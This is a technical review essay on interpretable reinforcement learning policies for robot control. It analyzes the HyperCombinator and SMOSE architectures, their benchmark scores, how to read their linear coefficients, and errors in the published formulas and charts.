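WIMLE's 0.871 is not directly comparable to the 0.87 that SAC achieved in the HyperCombinator experiments, because the two sets of tasks are very different. Seven of the 16 tasks in this table involve a humanoid or a dog, and SAC almost completely fails on those. A HyperCombinator that comes within a few percent of SAC could therefore be far behind the best current agents.

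*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced SimbaV2, gives average returns after one million steps of 916 for SimbaV2 and 352 for SAC on Humanoid stand, 651 and 273 on Humanoid walk, and 194 and 116 on Humanoid run. HC8 and HC64 are sample-efficient only compared with SAC. They learned to stand much sooner than SAC, but their lead came between one and three million steps, when SimbaV2 would already have been trained.

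The gap is smaller on easier tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that also learn a model of their environment, average 917 and 914 on Cheetah run, compared with about 800 for the larger SAC networks that Wabartha and Pineau trained. These comparisons are approximate because the SimbaV2 experiments held each action for two simulator steps, while the HyperCombinator and its SAC baseline chose a new action at every step.

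Some of this progress might carry over to gated linear policies. WIMLE builds on SAC and adds better training data and a better critic. SimbaV2 puts most of its capacity into its critics, which each have two blocks of 512 units, while its actor has one block of 128. A HyperCombinator could use the same critics without becoming harder to interpret.

It is unclear whether a stronger critic would help the HyperCombinator as much as it would help an unrestricted network. In the runs of five million steps, SAC eventually caught up with or passed the HyperCombinator, which suggests that the actor's limits matter more as training improves. A stronger critic might bring a gated policy to its limit sooner and then widen the gap to an unrestricted network. Wabartha and Pineau combined their actor only with SAC and RIS, so we can't tell from their results.

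### Images and physical robots

All the HyperCombinator's tests used physical quantities, such as positions and joint angles, as inputs. Wabartha and Pineau chose these inputs because a coefficient is useful to a reader only if its feature means something. Many robots rely on cameras instead. *V-Simba* (2026) tests agents on 29 control tasks that require learning from images.

Linear rules would be harder to interpret if the robot relied on a camera. In addition to the mazes, the original RIS experiments included a robot arm that had to push a puck, guided by color images of 84 by 84 pixels. A linear rule on the raw image would need 21,168 coefficients per motor, and a single pixel's coefficient would explain almost nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues used a network to compress each image into 16 numbers. Rules based on those numbers would be short, but a person would first have to work out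 what each number represents.

The HyperCombinator has also been tested only in simulation, while later versions of its baseline, SAC, already control physical robots. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a version of SAC on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators and transferred a walking policy to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Training that policy took minutes, compared with hours for PPO. If a gated linear policy controlled such a robot, sensor errors near the borders between regions could cause extra jumps in torque.

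## What the coefficients and choices explain

Limiting a policy to a short list of rules usually lowers its return somewhat, but lets a person read it. Wabartha and Pineau name six properties that a readable policy should have and conclude that the HyperCombinator has four of them. It lacks a gate that people can understand and an account of which features make the agent succeed.

### Six properties of a readable policy

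| Property | Meaning | Does the HyperCombinator have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-policy transparency | A person can easily follow how the chosen rule turns features into an action. | Yes, because each rule is a weighted sum. |
| Assignation transparency | A person can easily follow how the policy chose that rule. | No, because the gate is a neural network. |
| Separation | The policy uses a single rule at each step, in training and afterwards. | Yes, because the gate's output is a one-hot vector. |
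| Counterfactual reasoning | A person can compare the chosen rule with the others that were available. | Yes, because the designer limits the number of rules. |
| Generalization | A rule also applies to similar states. | Yes, because a few rules have to cover many states. |
| Causality | A person can say how each feature influenced success at the task. | No, because a coefficient describes only an action. |

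The SAC network on Cheetah run has too many linear functions for anyone to compare, and it uses most of them only once in an episode. The HyperCombinator has fewer linear functions and reuses them more often, but how much it improves on SAC depends on its number of rules. HC8 has 28 pairs of rules to compare, while HC64 has 2,016.

Generalization is the least well supported of the four. With a short list, each rule has to cover many states, but those states don't have to be similar, because a neural gate can assign one rule to scattered regions. On Cheetah run, HC8 keeps the same rule for several steps in a row, which suggests its regions are fairly large, at least along the path the agent follows.

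The coefficients show how the agent turned its features into a particular action, and the sequence of chosen rules shows how it behaved over time. Wabartha and Pineau call the first low-level interpretability and the second high-level interpretability.

### Coefficients on Cartpole

In Cartpole swingup, an agent moves a cart left and right to swing up a hanging pole and then balance it. The five features are the cart's position and velocity, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. There is only one motor, so each rule has five coefficients. Wabartha and Pineau define the angle so that its cosine is near 0 when the pole is upright and positive when it leans to the right. A positive action pushes the cart to the right.

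The trained HC8 agent uses some rules to swing the pole up and others to stabilize it. It balances mainly with one rule and sometimes alternates between that rule and another. Both have a large positive coefficient on the cosine, so if the pole leans to the right, the cart moves to the right to get back under it. Two other rules have nearly identical coefficients, and the agent uses one of them only during a long stretch of using the other. The eight rules therefore give about seven distinct responses.

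The main balancing rule also has a negative coefficient on the cart's velocity, so it pushes the cart to the left when the cart moves to the right. Wabartha and Pineau explain that this push restores balance because the pole tilts to the left when the cart moves to the right. That reason is not very convincing, because the cart tilts the pole only when it accelerates, and the rule already responds to tilt through the cosine.

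Balancing rules that engineers derive from the physics have the opposite sign. Kuczmann (2019), in *State Space Based Linear Controller Design for the Inverted Pendulum*, obtains a rule that amounts to

force = 82 × position + 262 × velocity + 5,116 × lean + 6,365 × tipping speed

where positive values mean to the right. Cal Poly Pomona's *Inverted Pendulum*, a set of lecture notes, treats a much smaller cart with some friction. Its rule has smaller coefficients, but the one on velocity is again positive, at 1.66.

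When the cart is rolling to the right, both rules push it further right, which makes the pole lean left. The controller then has to push left to get back under the pole, and this slows the cart. Braking the cart directly would tip the pole to the right.

For a single linear rule, the positive sign is a requirement. Near the upright position, the motion of the cart and pole depends on the roots of a polynomial,

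λ⁴ + p₁λ³ + p₂λ² + p₃λ + p₄

and the system settles only if all four coefficients p₁ to p₄ are positive. Kuczmann's equations for a cart without friction imply that

p₃ = c × (the rule's coefficient on velocity)

where c is positive for any masses and lengths. In Kuczmann's example c is about 0.061, and multiplying it by 262 gives 16, the value of p₃ that Kuczmann had chosen. If a rule has a negative coefficient on velocity, p₃ is negative too, so that rule alone can't bring the cart to rest with the pole upright.

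HC8 balances the pole anyway. It may succeed because the gate switches to another rule at the right moments, or because a slow drift reduces the reward only slightly in an episode of ten simulated seconds. The published coefficients don't show which explanation is right. They show exactly how the rule responds to velocity, but not whether that response helps the agent or whether the rest of the policy has to compensate for it. A direct test would be to set the coefficient to zero and measure the return, but Wabartha and Pineau don't report one. Without such tests, the policy lacks the causality property even in a task with only five features.

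### Choices on Cheetah run and in the mazes

Wabartha and Pineau plot the index of the active rule at each step. For HC8 on Cheetah run, the first 200 steps form a series of parallel diagonals. The agent keeps a rule for several steps, moves to another, and eventually returns to the beginning of the sequence. The SAC agent shows no such cycle because it almost never returns to an earlier linear function.

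The cycle describes the stride compactly, but it is weak evidence that each rule serves a distinct function. The gate selects the same rule whenever the same state occurs, and a running cheetah keeps returning to similar states. Any gate with a few large regions would therefore produce a repeating sequence, even if it divided the stride at arbitrary points.

The coefficients can show whether the rules in the cycle differ in substance. For one of the cheetah's six motors, the coefficients of rules 2 and 3 have the same sign on features 1 to 5 but opposite signs on feature 0. A reader can see from this where the two rules disagree, although Wabartha and Pineau identify the features only by number.

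The maze sequences are easier to connect with behavior. In the U-shaped maze, an HC8 agent alternated between rules 0 and 1 to walk straight and between rules 2 and 3 to rotate. Its use of rules 2 and 3 at the start of the episode indicated that the ant was initially facing the wrong way, which the return alone would not have shown. A video confirmed the ant's starting direction.

But such labels depend on the observer. Elsewhere, Wabartha and Pineau write that an HC8 agent in the same maze used rules 2 and 3 both to turn and to walk along the bottom corridor. If this is the same agent, "rotate" is too narrow a label for these rules.

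With more rules, the patterns were less dependable. An HC64 agent in the ω-shaped maze repeated one chain of rules for about 100 steps, then switched to another and hardly used the earlier rules again. Wabartha and Pineau conclude that the agent had specialized the first chain for the start of the route.

After 0.5 million training steps in the U-shaped maze, HC64 used clearly separate groups of rules for the two parts of the route. This structure faded as training continued, even though the ant reached the goal in fewer and fewer steps. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the agent may have tailored its rules too closely to this maze, or that the strong regularization pushed it to use as many rules as possible. The regularization prevents gate collapse, so if it caused the structure to fade, a setting that helps the agent learn also makes its choices harder to follow.

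An HC16 agent in the Π-shaped maze never developed an obvious pattern, even when it could solve the maze. Its individual actions were as transparent as those of any other HyperCombinator, but its sequence of choices did little to explain how it solved the maze.

Wabartha and Pineau trained 120 HyperCombinator agents in the mazes and published sequences for only a handful. These examples show that patterns can appear, fade or be absent, but not how often. A numerical measure, such as how accurately the last few rules predict the next one, could be used to compare all 120 agents.

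### How the patterns differ from options

Reinforcement learning already has a formal concept for units of behavior such as turning and walking. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced it in 1999 and called these units options. An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy, and a condition that ends it. Once an agent starts an option, it normally follows the policy until the end condition holds. For example, an option for turning right might start at any corner and end when the ant faces along the next corridor.

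A HyperCombinator has no such start and stop conditions. Its gate selects a rule afresh at every step, using only the current features. The ant may use the turning rules for 20 steps in a row, but only because the gate selected a turning rule at each step. The policy also has no unit that corresponds to walking, which is the name observers gave to the alternation between rules 0 and 1.

This difference limits what a reader can predict. Someone who knows an option's end condition knows when the turn will finish. With a HyperCombinator, earlier episodes may suggest that the ant will keep turning, but the gate could switch at the next step. In a sense, the borders of a rule's region are its start and stop conditions, but a neural gate doesn't represent them in a form that a person can read.

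Wabartha and Pineau present the absence of these conditions as a simplification, because the designer can replace the actor and leave the rest of the learning problem unchanged. They also call the patterns "temporal abstraction", a term researchers use for options. The term describes the plots, which condense hundreds of steps into a few phases, better than it describes the policy, which doesn't represent those phases.

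### From readable rules to an explained decision

The case for a gated linear policy rests on four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each feature measures something that a person understands.
2. A person can read a linear rule that uses such features.
3. The rules are few enough to read in full.
4. The rule shown for an action is the one that produced it.
5. The agent's decision is therefore explained.

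The premise about features largely holds for the robots in these experiments. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepMind Control Suite* that observations in physical tasks usually have meaningful units.

The premise about the rule in use is exactly true, because the policy uses the selected coefficients to compute the sum that determines the action. The other two premises need more qualification.

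### Scale and correlation

A linear rule is easy to calculate with, but its largest coefficient doesn't necessarily belong to the most important feature, because features can have different scales. On Cheetah run, the reward rises with forward speed up to 10 meters per second, so a good agent runs at several meters per second. Its joint angles, in radians, vary over a much smaller range.

Suppose a rule has a coefficient of 0.2 on forward speed and 1.0 on a knee angle. While the rule is active, the speed stays between 7.5 and 8.5 meters per second and the angle between −0.4 and 0.4 radians.

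| Measure | Forward speed | Knee angle |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Typical contribution to the sum | 1.6 | 0 |
| Largest change from the typical contribution | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The knee has the larger coefficient, but the speed makes the larger contribution. That contribution alone would drive the motor to 92 percent of its limit, since tanh(1.6) is 0.92. The speed's contribution hardly varies, however, so the knee accounts for most of the change from one step to the next. Explaining why the motor is pushing so hard therefore requires the contributions, and explaining why the command has just changed requires how much they vary. The charts by Wabartha and Pineau show raw coefficients, and their listed settings for the control tasks don't include rescaling of the features.

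Correlated features cause a different problem. A coefficient gives the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay the same, which may be physically impossible. In Cartpole, for instance, the sine and cosine describe the same angle, so neither can change alone.

This does little harm near the upright position. If the pole goes from upright to a lean of 0.1 radians, the cosine rises by 0.10 and the sine falls by only 0.005, so the coefficient on the cosine captures almost the whole effect. But if the lean increases from 1.2 to 1.3 radians, the cosine rises by 0.03 and the sine falls by 0.09. The effect then depends mainly on the coefficient on the sine, and a reader has to combine both coefficients to predict it.

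Training can also produce arbitrary coefficients when features move together. Suppose a knee and an ankle always have equal angles in the states that a rule covers. These three rules then give exactly the same actions:

3 × knee − 2 × ankle

1 × knee

0.5 × knee + 0.5 × ankle

The reward gives no reason to prefer one of these rules over the others, yet the ankle appears harmful in one, irrelevant in another and helpful in the last. Real joints rarely move in perfect unison, but the closer they come to it, the less we can infer from the sign of a single coefficient. The problem may be worse for a specialized rule. A rule that covers only one phase of the stride applies to a narrow range of postures, and features that vary independently over the whole stride may be strongly related within that phase.

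A designer can partly remedy this by rescaling the features before training, reporting each coefficient multiplied by its feature's typical variation, or repeating the training to see which signs recur. These steps don't change the policy's form, so they would be compatible with a HyperCombinator. To compare signs across runs, however, a person would first have to match the rules, which may have different numbers and cover different regions in each run.

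### How many coefficients there are to read

The number of coefficients is the number of rules times the number of features times the number of motors. The table uses the Control Suite task sizes listed in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on planning for robot control.

| Task | Features | Motors | Coefficients in one rule | In eight rules | In 64 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swingup | 5 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 320 |
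| Cheetah run | 17 | 6 | 102 | 816 | 6,528 |
| Dog run | 223 | 38 | 8,474 | 67,792 | 542,336 |

A person can study 40 coefficients in one sitting. The 816 coefficients for Cheetah run would fit on a few printed pages, but a reader would have to keep track of how six motors interact. HC64 has 6,528 coefficients, which someone would more likely consult about a particular action than read in full. For the dog, even one rule is too long to take in.

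A policy can therefore have few rules and still be too long to read. Having fewer rules also tended to reduce performance, since HC64 generally scored closer to SAC than HC8 did. Experiments with readers are needed to measure how much people understand from such lists.

Many coefficients may be close to zero, and some rules may be near-duplicates, as on Cartpole. But the HyperCombinator's training doesn't encourage either, because it has no penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients and its entropy bonus rewards spreading the gate's choices across all the rules. A designer who wants a shorter description of the policy would have to add such a penalty or merge similar rules after training.

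### A feature that acts only through the gate

The four premises cover only what a rule computes, but an action also depends on which rule the gate selects. The conclusion therefore would not follow even if all four premises were true without qualification.

A small example shows how much this can leave out. Suppose an agent has two features, its posture p and its distance d from a wall, and two rules:

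| Rule | Coefficient on p | Coefficient on d | When the gate selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | d is greater than 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | d is 1 or less |

With p at 0.5 and no bias, rule 1 gives an action of tanh(1), or 0.76, and rule 2 gives −0.76. The distance alone decides the direction, although its coefficient is zero in every rule. Someone who read every coefficient but not the gate would conclude that the agent ignores the wall.

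Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that a feature can help choose all the coefficients and still have a coefficient of zero itself, so they don't claim that the HyperCombinator measures how important each feature is. In the mazes, for example, a walking rule might give no weight to the goal's position while the gate uses it to decide when the ant should turn.

A coefficient can also have the wrong sign for a change in input that activates a different rule. Suppose one rule computes −0.2x when x is below 1, and another computes 0.5x otherwise. At x = 0.9, the active coefficient is negative, so raising x appears to lower the action. But if x rises to 1.1, the sum before tanh jumps from −0.18 to 0.55. The coefficient is correct within its region, but a reader who can't see the border can't tell how far it applies.

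One could probe the gate by changing one feature at a time and recording when its choice changes. This would reveal the wall's influence in the example above. But with 17 features, the probe could cover only a small sample of the possible states, and its summary would be a post-hoc explanation, with the weaknesses that functional interpretability was meant to avoid.

### Push left or push right

The gap is widest when the rules are simplest. A policy for one motor might have just two rules, "push left at full power" and "push right at full power." Anyone can understand both rules, only one acts at a time, and the list is complete. The policy meets the requirements for readable rules but explains almost nothing, because its performance depends entirely on when the hidden gate selects each rule.

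Engineers call this bang-bang control, and control theory shows that it can be optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and that the motor's effect is proportional to the action a, which lies between −1 and 1. At any moment, the part of the objective that depends on the action is then

m × a

where m is the future reward to be gained per unit of push to the right. If m is positive, the best action is 1, and if m is negative, the best action is −1. A moderate push is never better unless m is exactly zero. If the reward also charges a² for effort, the agent has to maximize m × a − a². The best action is then m/2 as long as this lies within the motor's limits, so moderate pushes become useful.

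Cheetah run is a task that does not penalize effort, since Tassa and colleagues based its reward only on forward speed. The theory strictly applies only to continuous time, whereas a simulator advances in small steps, so experiments need to test whether it holds there.

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) altered four learning algorithms, including SAC and PPO, so that the agent could choose only the minimum or maximum command for each motor. On Control Suite tasks that included Cheetah run, these agents generally performed as well as ordinary ones. For SAC, the researchers trained the discrete choices with a straight-through estimator, the same kind of method that trains the HyperCombinator's gate.

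Ordinary agents also tended toward extreme commands even when they could choose moderate ones, particularly on the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks. To separate the final behavior from the effects of exploration, Seyde and colleagues trained bang-bang students to copy ordinary agents. The students did well on every task except the humanoid one.

Cartpole was a partial exception. The ordinary agent pushed at full power to swing the pole up but used commands near zero to keep it balanced. The bang-bang agent could also balance the pole, but it kept incurring the task's penalty for large actions. HC8 has a similar split between swinging up and balancing, and its balancing rules respond to small changes in the pole's lean. The linear coefficients matter in that phase because a fixed command can't provide a graded response.

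On Cheetah run, the comparison is less favorable to the coefficients. The cheetah has six motors, so two commands per motor give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, the same as the number of rules in HC64. The rules share a bias, so no rule has its own constant, but a feature that stays positive can serve as one. If the cheetah is running at 5 meters per second, a coefficient of 1 on forward speed gives tanh(5), or 0.9999, and a coefficient of −1 gives −0.9999. Once the cheetah is moving, HC64 could therefore closely imitate any bang-bang policy with one trivial rule per combination, using only its gate to determine when each rule applies.

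HC8 has room for only eight of the 64 combinations, so its coefficients may have to contribute more to its performance, though a repetitive gait may need only a few combinations. The results of Seyde and colleagues show that a high return on Cheetah run is compatible with rules that explain nothing, but they don't show that a trained HyperCombinator behaves this way. A simple test would be to replace each rule with its average command and measure the return again. If the return barely fell, the policy's skill would come mainly from how the gate chooses between rules.

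The relative sizes of the gate and the rules add to the suspicion. HC8's gate for Cheetah run has about 2.1 million parameters, while the rules have 816 coefficients. Parameter counts don't measure influence, since even a huge gate can only pick one of eight rules per step. But the gate's complex partition is a likely reason HC8 far outscored small SAC networks that used about as few linear functions.

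Bang-bang behavior is less likely to be a problem on physical robots, because designers have reason to discourage large, sudden commands that waste energy and wear out parts. They can do so by penalizing effort, which should also give the coefficients more influence on the actions. But Seyde and colleagues found that such penalties can hamper exploration, and that they lowered performance on the Quadruped task as measured by the original reward.

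### What remains when the gate is hidden

Wabartha and Pineau reply that their policy is interpretable given the choice of sub-policy. They accept that it "ultimately does not fully answer 'why' an action was taken," but consider it a significant step compared with other deep reinforcement learning agents. They therefore give up the claim that the whole decision is explained and defend a narrower one, that a person can explain exactly how the agent responded once the gate had chosen a sub-policy.

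The narrower claim has practical value because the list of rules is complete. A person can use it to limit what the agent might do without understanding the gate at all. Take three rules with coefficients of (2, 0.5), (−1, 0) and (0, −1.5) and a shared bias of 0.1, and suppose that both features stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest possible sum comes from the rule with coefficients (2, 0.5):

2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.35

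The smallest value, −1.15, comes from the same rule. After tanh, every action therefore lies between −0.82 and 0.87, regardless of the gate's output. An engineer could use the same method to check that a motor never receives a dangerous command within a given range of states.

The list can also help locate a fault. If the robot makes a bad move, an engineer can calculate what each of the other rules would have done in the same state. If one of them would have produced a good action, the fault is in the gate; otherwise, the list lacks a suitable rule for that state. An ordinary network does not separate choosing a response from carrying it out in this way.

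The value of these uses depends on the rules. If the rules are "push left" and "push right," the possible actions cover the full range, so the limits exclude nothing. One of the two rules will usually be acceptable at any moment, so nearly every fault will lie in the gate. To explain those faults, an engineer would need a readable gate, such as the linear one in SMOSE.

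## Replacing the hidden gate with a linear one

SMOSE (Sparse Mixture of Shallow Experts) uses a linear gate to choose among eight linear rules. The gate computes a weighted sum of the features for each rule, and the rule with the highest sum determines the action. Vincze and colleagues call the rules "experts" and the gate a "router".

The earlier agent reverses direction within 1 unit of a wall. A linear gate could give rule 1 the distance d as its score and rule 2 the constant 1. These scores show that the agent's direction depends on its distance from the wall, even though d has a coefficient of zero in both rules.

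### The shapes a linear gate can make

The gate's score for rule k is Θₖ · x + cₖ, where Θₖ is a list of coefficients and cₖ a constant. Rule k acts where, for every other rule j,

(Θₖ − Θⱼ) · x + (cₖ − cⱼ) > 0

Each comparison divides the state space along a flat border. With eight rules, seven comparisons define each region, so it has at most seven flat sides. Each region is also convex, so if a rule applies to two states, it applies to every state on the straight line between them. The HyperCombinator's neural gate doesn't guarantee either property.

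The drawback of a linear gate is that a rule can't cover two separate regions or surround another rule's region. Suppose one rule should balance a pole whenever it leans less than 0.3 radians to either side, and another should swing it up the rest of the time. If lean is the only feature, the swinging rule needs a region on each side of the balancing rule's, which requires two copies of the swinging rule and takes up two places on the list. If the cosine of the lean is also a feature, a single border at 0.955 separates the nearly upright states from all the others. The regions a linear gate can separate therefore depend heavily on which features the designer supplies.

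The published formulas leave out the constants cₖ. Without them, doubling every feature would double every score, and the same score would still be highest. All the regions would therefore be wedges that meet at the origin, which would make the gate for the wall impossible.

The published parameter counts show that the constants exist. The simulated robot in Walker2d has 17 features and six motors, so the count is

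gate: 8 × (17 + 1) = 144

each rule: 2 × 6 × (17 + 1) = 216

total: 144 + 8 × 216 = 1,872

The total matches the one Vincze and colleagues report. Without the constants, it would be 1,768. The factor of 2 comes in because half of each rule's numbers set the exploration noise. The agent no longer uses that half after training, which leaves 1,008 numbers to read. HC8 has 822 readable numbers for a robot of this size, not counting its unreadable gate.

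### How the gradient reaches the gate

As printed, SMOSE's gate applies a softmax to the scores, then replaces the highest weight with 1 and the others with 0. The resulting one-hot vector has a zero derivative, the same problem that forced the HyperCombinator to use an approximate gradient. Yet Vincze and colleagues write that applying the softmax first lets the gradient reach all the gate's coefficients. They took the idea from *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2021), which describes an image classifier that sends each part of an image to a few of its many small networks.

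The classifier's top-1 step keeps the winner's softmax weight, unlike the step printed in SMOSE. Weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 become 0, 0 and 0.7, and the classifier multiplies the third expert's output by 0.7. That number depends on all three scores, so the gradient reaches all of them. Riquelme and colleagues explain that selecting first and applying the softmax afterwards gives almost no gradient when only one expert is active. This is because the softmax of a single score is always 1. *SAC-MoE* rescales the weights of its selected experts to add up to 1, so it would have the same problem if it selected only one.

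The training that SMOSE describes therefore makes sense only if the winning rule's softmax weight is still used in some way. The program might multiply the rule's output by this weight, as the classifier does, or use a straight-through estimator, as the HyperCombinator does. The paper doesn't mention a straight-through step, which makes multiplication more likely, but multiplication contradicts the printed definition. If the program did neither, only the penalties that balance the rules could train the gate, and they don't depend on reward.

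The two methods train the gate to do different things. The earlier example had three rules with sums of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.7 and weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and here we assume that a higher output would be better.

| Rule | Sum | Gradient for its score if the weight multiplies the output | Straight-through gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.098 | −0.048 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.049 | −0.064 |
| 3 (acting) | 0.7 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

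The straight-through gradient lowers rule 2's score the most because rule 2 would push the wrong way, whereas multiplication lowers rule 1's score the most because, of the two inactive rules, it has the larger weight. With multiplication, the gradient indicates whether the gate should strengthen or weaken the acting rule, but not what the other rules would have done.

The choice also affects readability. If the trained agent still multiplies by the softmax weight, rule 3 acts at 70 percent of its listed strength in this state and at a different strength in the next, so the policy is no longer linear within a region.

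### Keeping all eight rules in use

To prevent gate collapse, Vincze and colleagues added two penalties from the image classifier to SAC's actor loss. Each one measures how unevenly the gate treats the rules across a batch of states:

penalty = ½ × (standard deviation / mean)²

The importance penalty applies this formula to the rules' total softmax weights. A small example from Riquelme and colleagues shows that this penalty isn't enough by itself. Three experts get weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on half the inputs, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the other half. Each expert's average weight is 0.5, but the second never has the highest weight.

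The load penalty therefore depends on how often each rule wins. A count of wins has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses a probability instead. The algorithm adds random noise to the scores, records the winning score, and calculates each rule's probability of reaching that score with fresh noise. This gives a gradient to rules that narrowly lose. With eight rules, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/8, so a rule whose score is 0.1 too low would win about 21 percent of the time, and one whose score is 0.5 too low almost never would.

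The formulas printed for SMOSE can't be quite right. They use the rule's output where the classifier's formulas use the gate's score. For Walker2d, that output is a list of six torques, which don't show how often the gate selects the rule. *Spatial Mixture-of-Experts* (2022) also restates both penalties with the gate's output. According to its description, SMOSE adds noise to the gate's scores for the load penalty, which would be pointless if the penalty didn't depend on them. The most likely explanation is a misprint, although Vincze and colleagues repeat the formulas on their conference poster.

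They multiply the sum of the penalties by 0.1, ten times the weight used for the image classifier. If the gate gave all its weight to one rule, each penalty would be 3.5 and the loss would rise by 0.7. The HyperCombinator's entropy bonus can change the loss by only about 0.002.

*Spatial Mixture-of-Experts* warns that balancing how often experts are used may not suit experts that specialize in rare cases. A rule for recovering from a stumble should rarely be used, but SMOSE's penalties push the gate to use it as often as the rules for ordinary walking.

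### Scores on six MuJoCo tasks

Vincze and colleagues trained SMOSE for one million steps on each of six tasks, with ten random seeds, and tested every policy in 100 episodes. They compared it with SAC networks of three sizes. The large one is the standard SAC actor, with about 70,000 parameters. The medium one has roughly as many parameters as all of SMOSE, and the small one has roughly as many as SMOSE's gate plus one rule.

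| Task | SMOSE | Large SAC | Medium SAC | Small SAC | Best earlier interpretable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,358 | 4,021 | 2,967 | 1,090 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,636 | 3,224 | 3,076 | 2,005 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 5,255 | 4,894 | 4,163 | 2,211 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 11,810 | 8,992 | 7,214 | 6,389 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −3.8 | −4.0 | −4.8 | −58.5 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 69 | 72 | 59 | 280 |

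SMOSE came within about 3 percent of the large network on Walker2d and slightly beat it on Hopper, where both smaller networks did better than either. On Ant and HalfCheetah, SMOSE scored 38 percent lower than the large network. Three of the ten Ant runs ended badly and pulled the average down.

The HyperCombinator's scores come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has different tasks and rewards, so they can't show which of the two systems performs better.

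On HalfCheetah, SMOSE scored slightly higher with eight linear rules than the small network did. The network's 372 parameters are consistent with a single hidden layer of 12 units. If it uses ReLUs, such a network can have up to 2¹² = 4,096 activation patterns, each with its own linear rule.

The last column is less reliable than the others because Vincze and colleagues estimated its scores from plots in earlier papers. On Hopper and Ant, the best earlier method was Metric-40, a mixture of 40 interpretable experts. On the other tasks, it was one of two forms of genetic programming, which evolves short programs by mutation and selection. Metric-40 has the same score and spread for Ant and HalfCheetah, 2,210.5 ± 175.5, so one entry is probably a copying error. If the Ant entry is wrong, SMOSE's lead on that task is unknown.

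SMOSE scores almost four times as high as earlier interpretable methods on Walker2d, but only 14 to 47 percent higher on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah. In their poster, Vincze and colleagues claim twice the performance of earlier interpretable methods. According to the poster, genetic programming uses ten times as many interactions with the environment as SMOSE.

The table lacks a baseline with one linear rule and no gate. The single linear policies that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained in 2017 scored higher than SMOSE on Walker, Hopper, Ant and Swimmer. The training method and amount of training were different, and the tasks may differ in detail, so these scores don't prove that the gate is useless. On HalfCheetah, however, SMOSE scored well above the single linear rules that random search found. Training SMOSE with just one rule would show how much the gate contributes.

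The Swimmer result is probably due more to the training algorithm than to the policy's form. A single linear rule can score 366 on a version of that task, while even the SAC networks stayed below 75.

### From three rules to 32

Vincze and colleagues also varied the number of rules.

| Task | 3 rules | 5 rules | 8 rules | 16 rules | 32 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,921 | 4,209 | 4,224 | 4,460 | 4,178 |
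| Hopper | 2,358 | 2,521 | 2,816 | 3,213 | 3,329 |
| Ant | 3,217 | 3,177 | 3,245 | 3,243 | 3,523 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,350 | 7,074 | 7,310 | 7,925 | 7,970 |
| Reacher | −6.57 | −6.23 | −5.49 | −4.94 | −4.95 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 46 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

They chose eight rules as a compromise between performance and the effort of reading the policy. This is reasonable, but the case for eight over three is weak on some tasks. On Ant and Swimmer, three rules did about as well as eight, and on HalfCheetah three rules kept 87 percent of the score.

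On HalfCheetah, increasing the number of rules from eight to 32 raised SMOSE's score by 9 percent, to about two-thirds of that of SAC's large network, but quadrupled the number of coefficients to read. The remaining gap could come from the flat borders, the linear rules or the training of the gate. Giving SMOSE a neural gate and changing nothing else would help separate these causes.

### Reading two rules for a robot arm

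In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a randomly placed target. The reward penalizes distance from the target and large torques. The best SMOSE policy relies almost entirely on four of the 11 features: the target's coordinates, x and y, and the gaps Δx and Δy. The gaps are the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's, so a positive Δy means the fingertip is above the target.

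Vincze and colleagues publish a chart of the larger coefficients for every rule. For rules 2 and 3, it gives

| | Gate's score | Torque on first joint | Torque on second joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | −3.5y + 8.3Δy | 3.1y − 2.7Δx − 4.5Δy | 2.8y − 3.0Δx + 3.4Δy |
| Rule 3 | 3.9y − 5.8Δy | 2.9y + 4.8Δx | −3.6x + 2.4Δx + 5.0Δy |

The chart and the text have different signs for rule 2. The written equation for the second joint has +3.0Δx and −3.4Δy, but the chart has the opposite signs. According to the accompanying explanation, which matches the equation, the joints respond to Δx in opposite ways, and this may balance the fingertip. In the chart, both joints respond to Δx in the same way and differ in their response to Δy instead. If the chart is right, the explanation is about a contrast that doesn't exist. The equation for rule 1 is also missing two coefficients, −7.1 and −8.2, although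 its explanation describes their signs correctly.

The gate's scores are easy to misread for another reason. Adding the same amount to all eight scores changes nothing, so only the differences between them matter. Rule 1's score is 2.7y − 5.6Δy, and subtracting it from rule 3's gives

1.2y − 0.2Δy

Rule 3 thus scores higher than rule 1 mainly when the target's y coordinate is positive. Vincze and colleagues write that this happens when y has a high magnitude, but a large negative y lowers rule 3's score relative to rule 1's. Rule 4's score exceeds rule 3's by 0.2y + 2.1Δx − 0.2Δy, so for rule 3 to outscore rule 4 as well, the fingertip usually has to be to the left of the target. This isn't apparent from rule 3's score alone, which hardly depends on Δx.

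A reader also has to know which values a feature can take. One Walker2d rule has a coefficient of −2.1 on torso height in its score. The height is positive when the torso is above the ground, so this term mostly lowers the rule's score by an amount that varies a little as the robot bobs up and down. Vincze and colleagues instead infer that the gate probably selects the rule when the height is negative.

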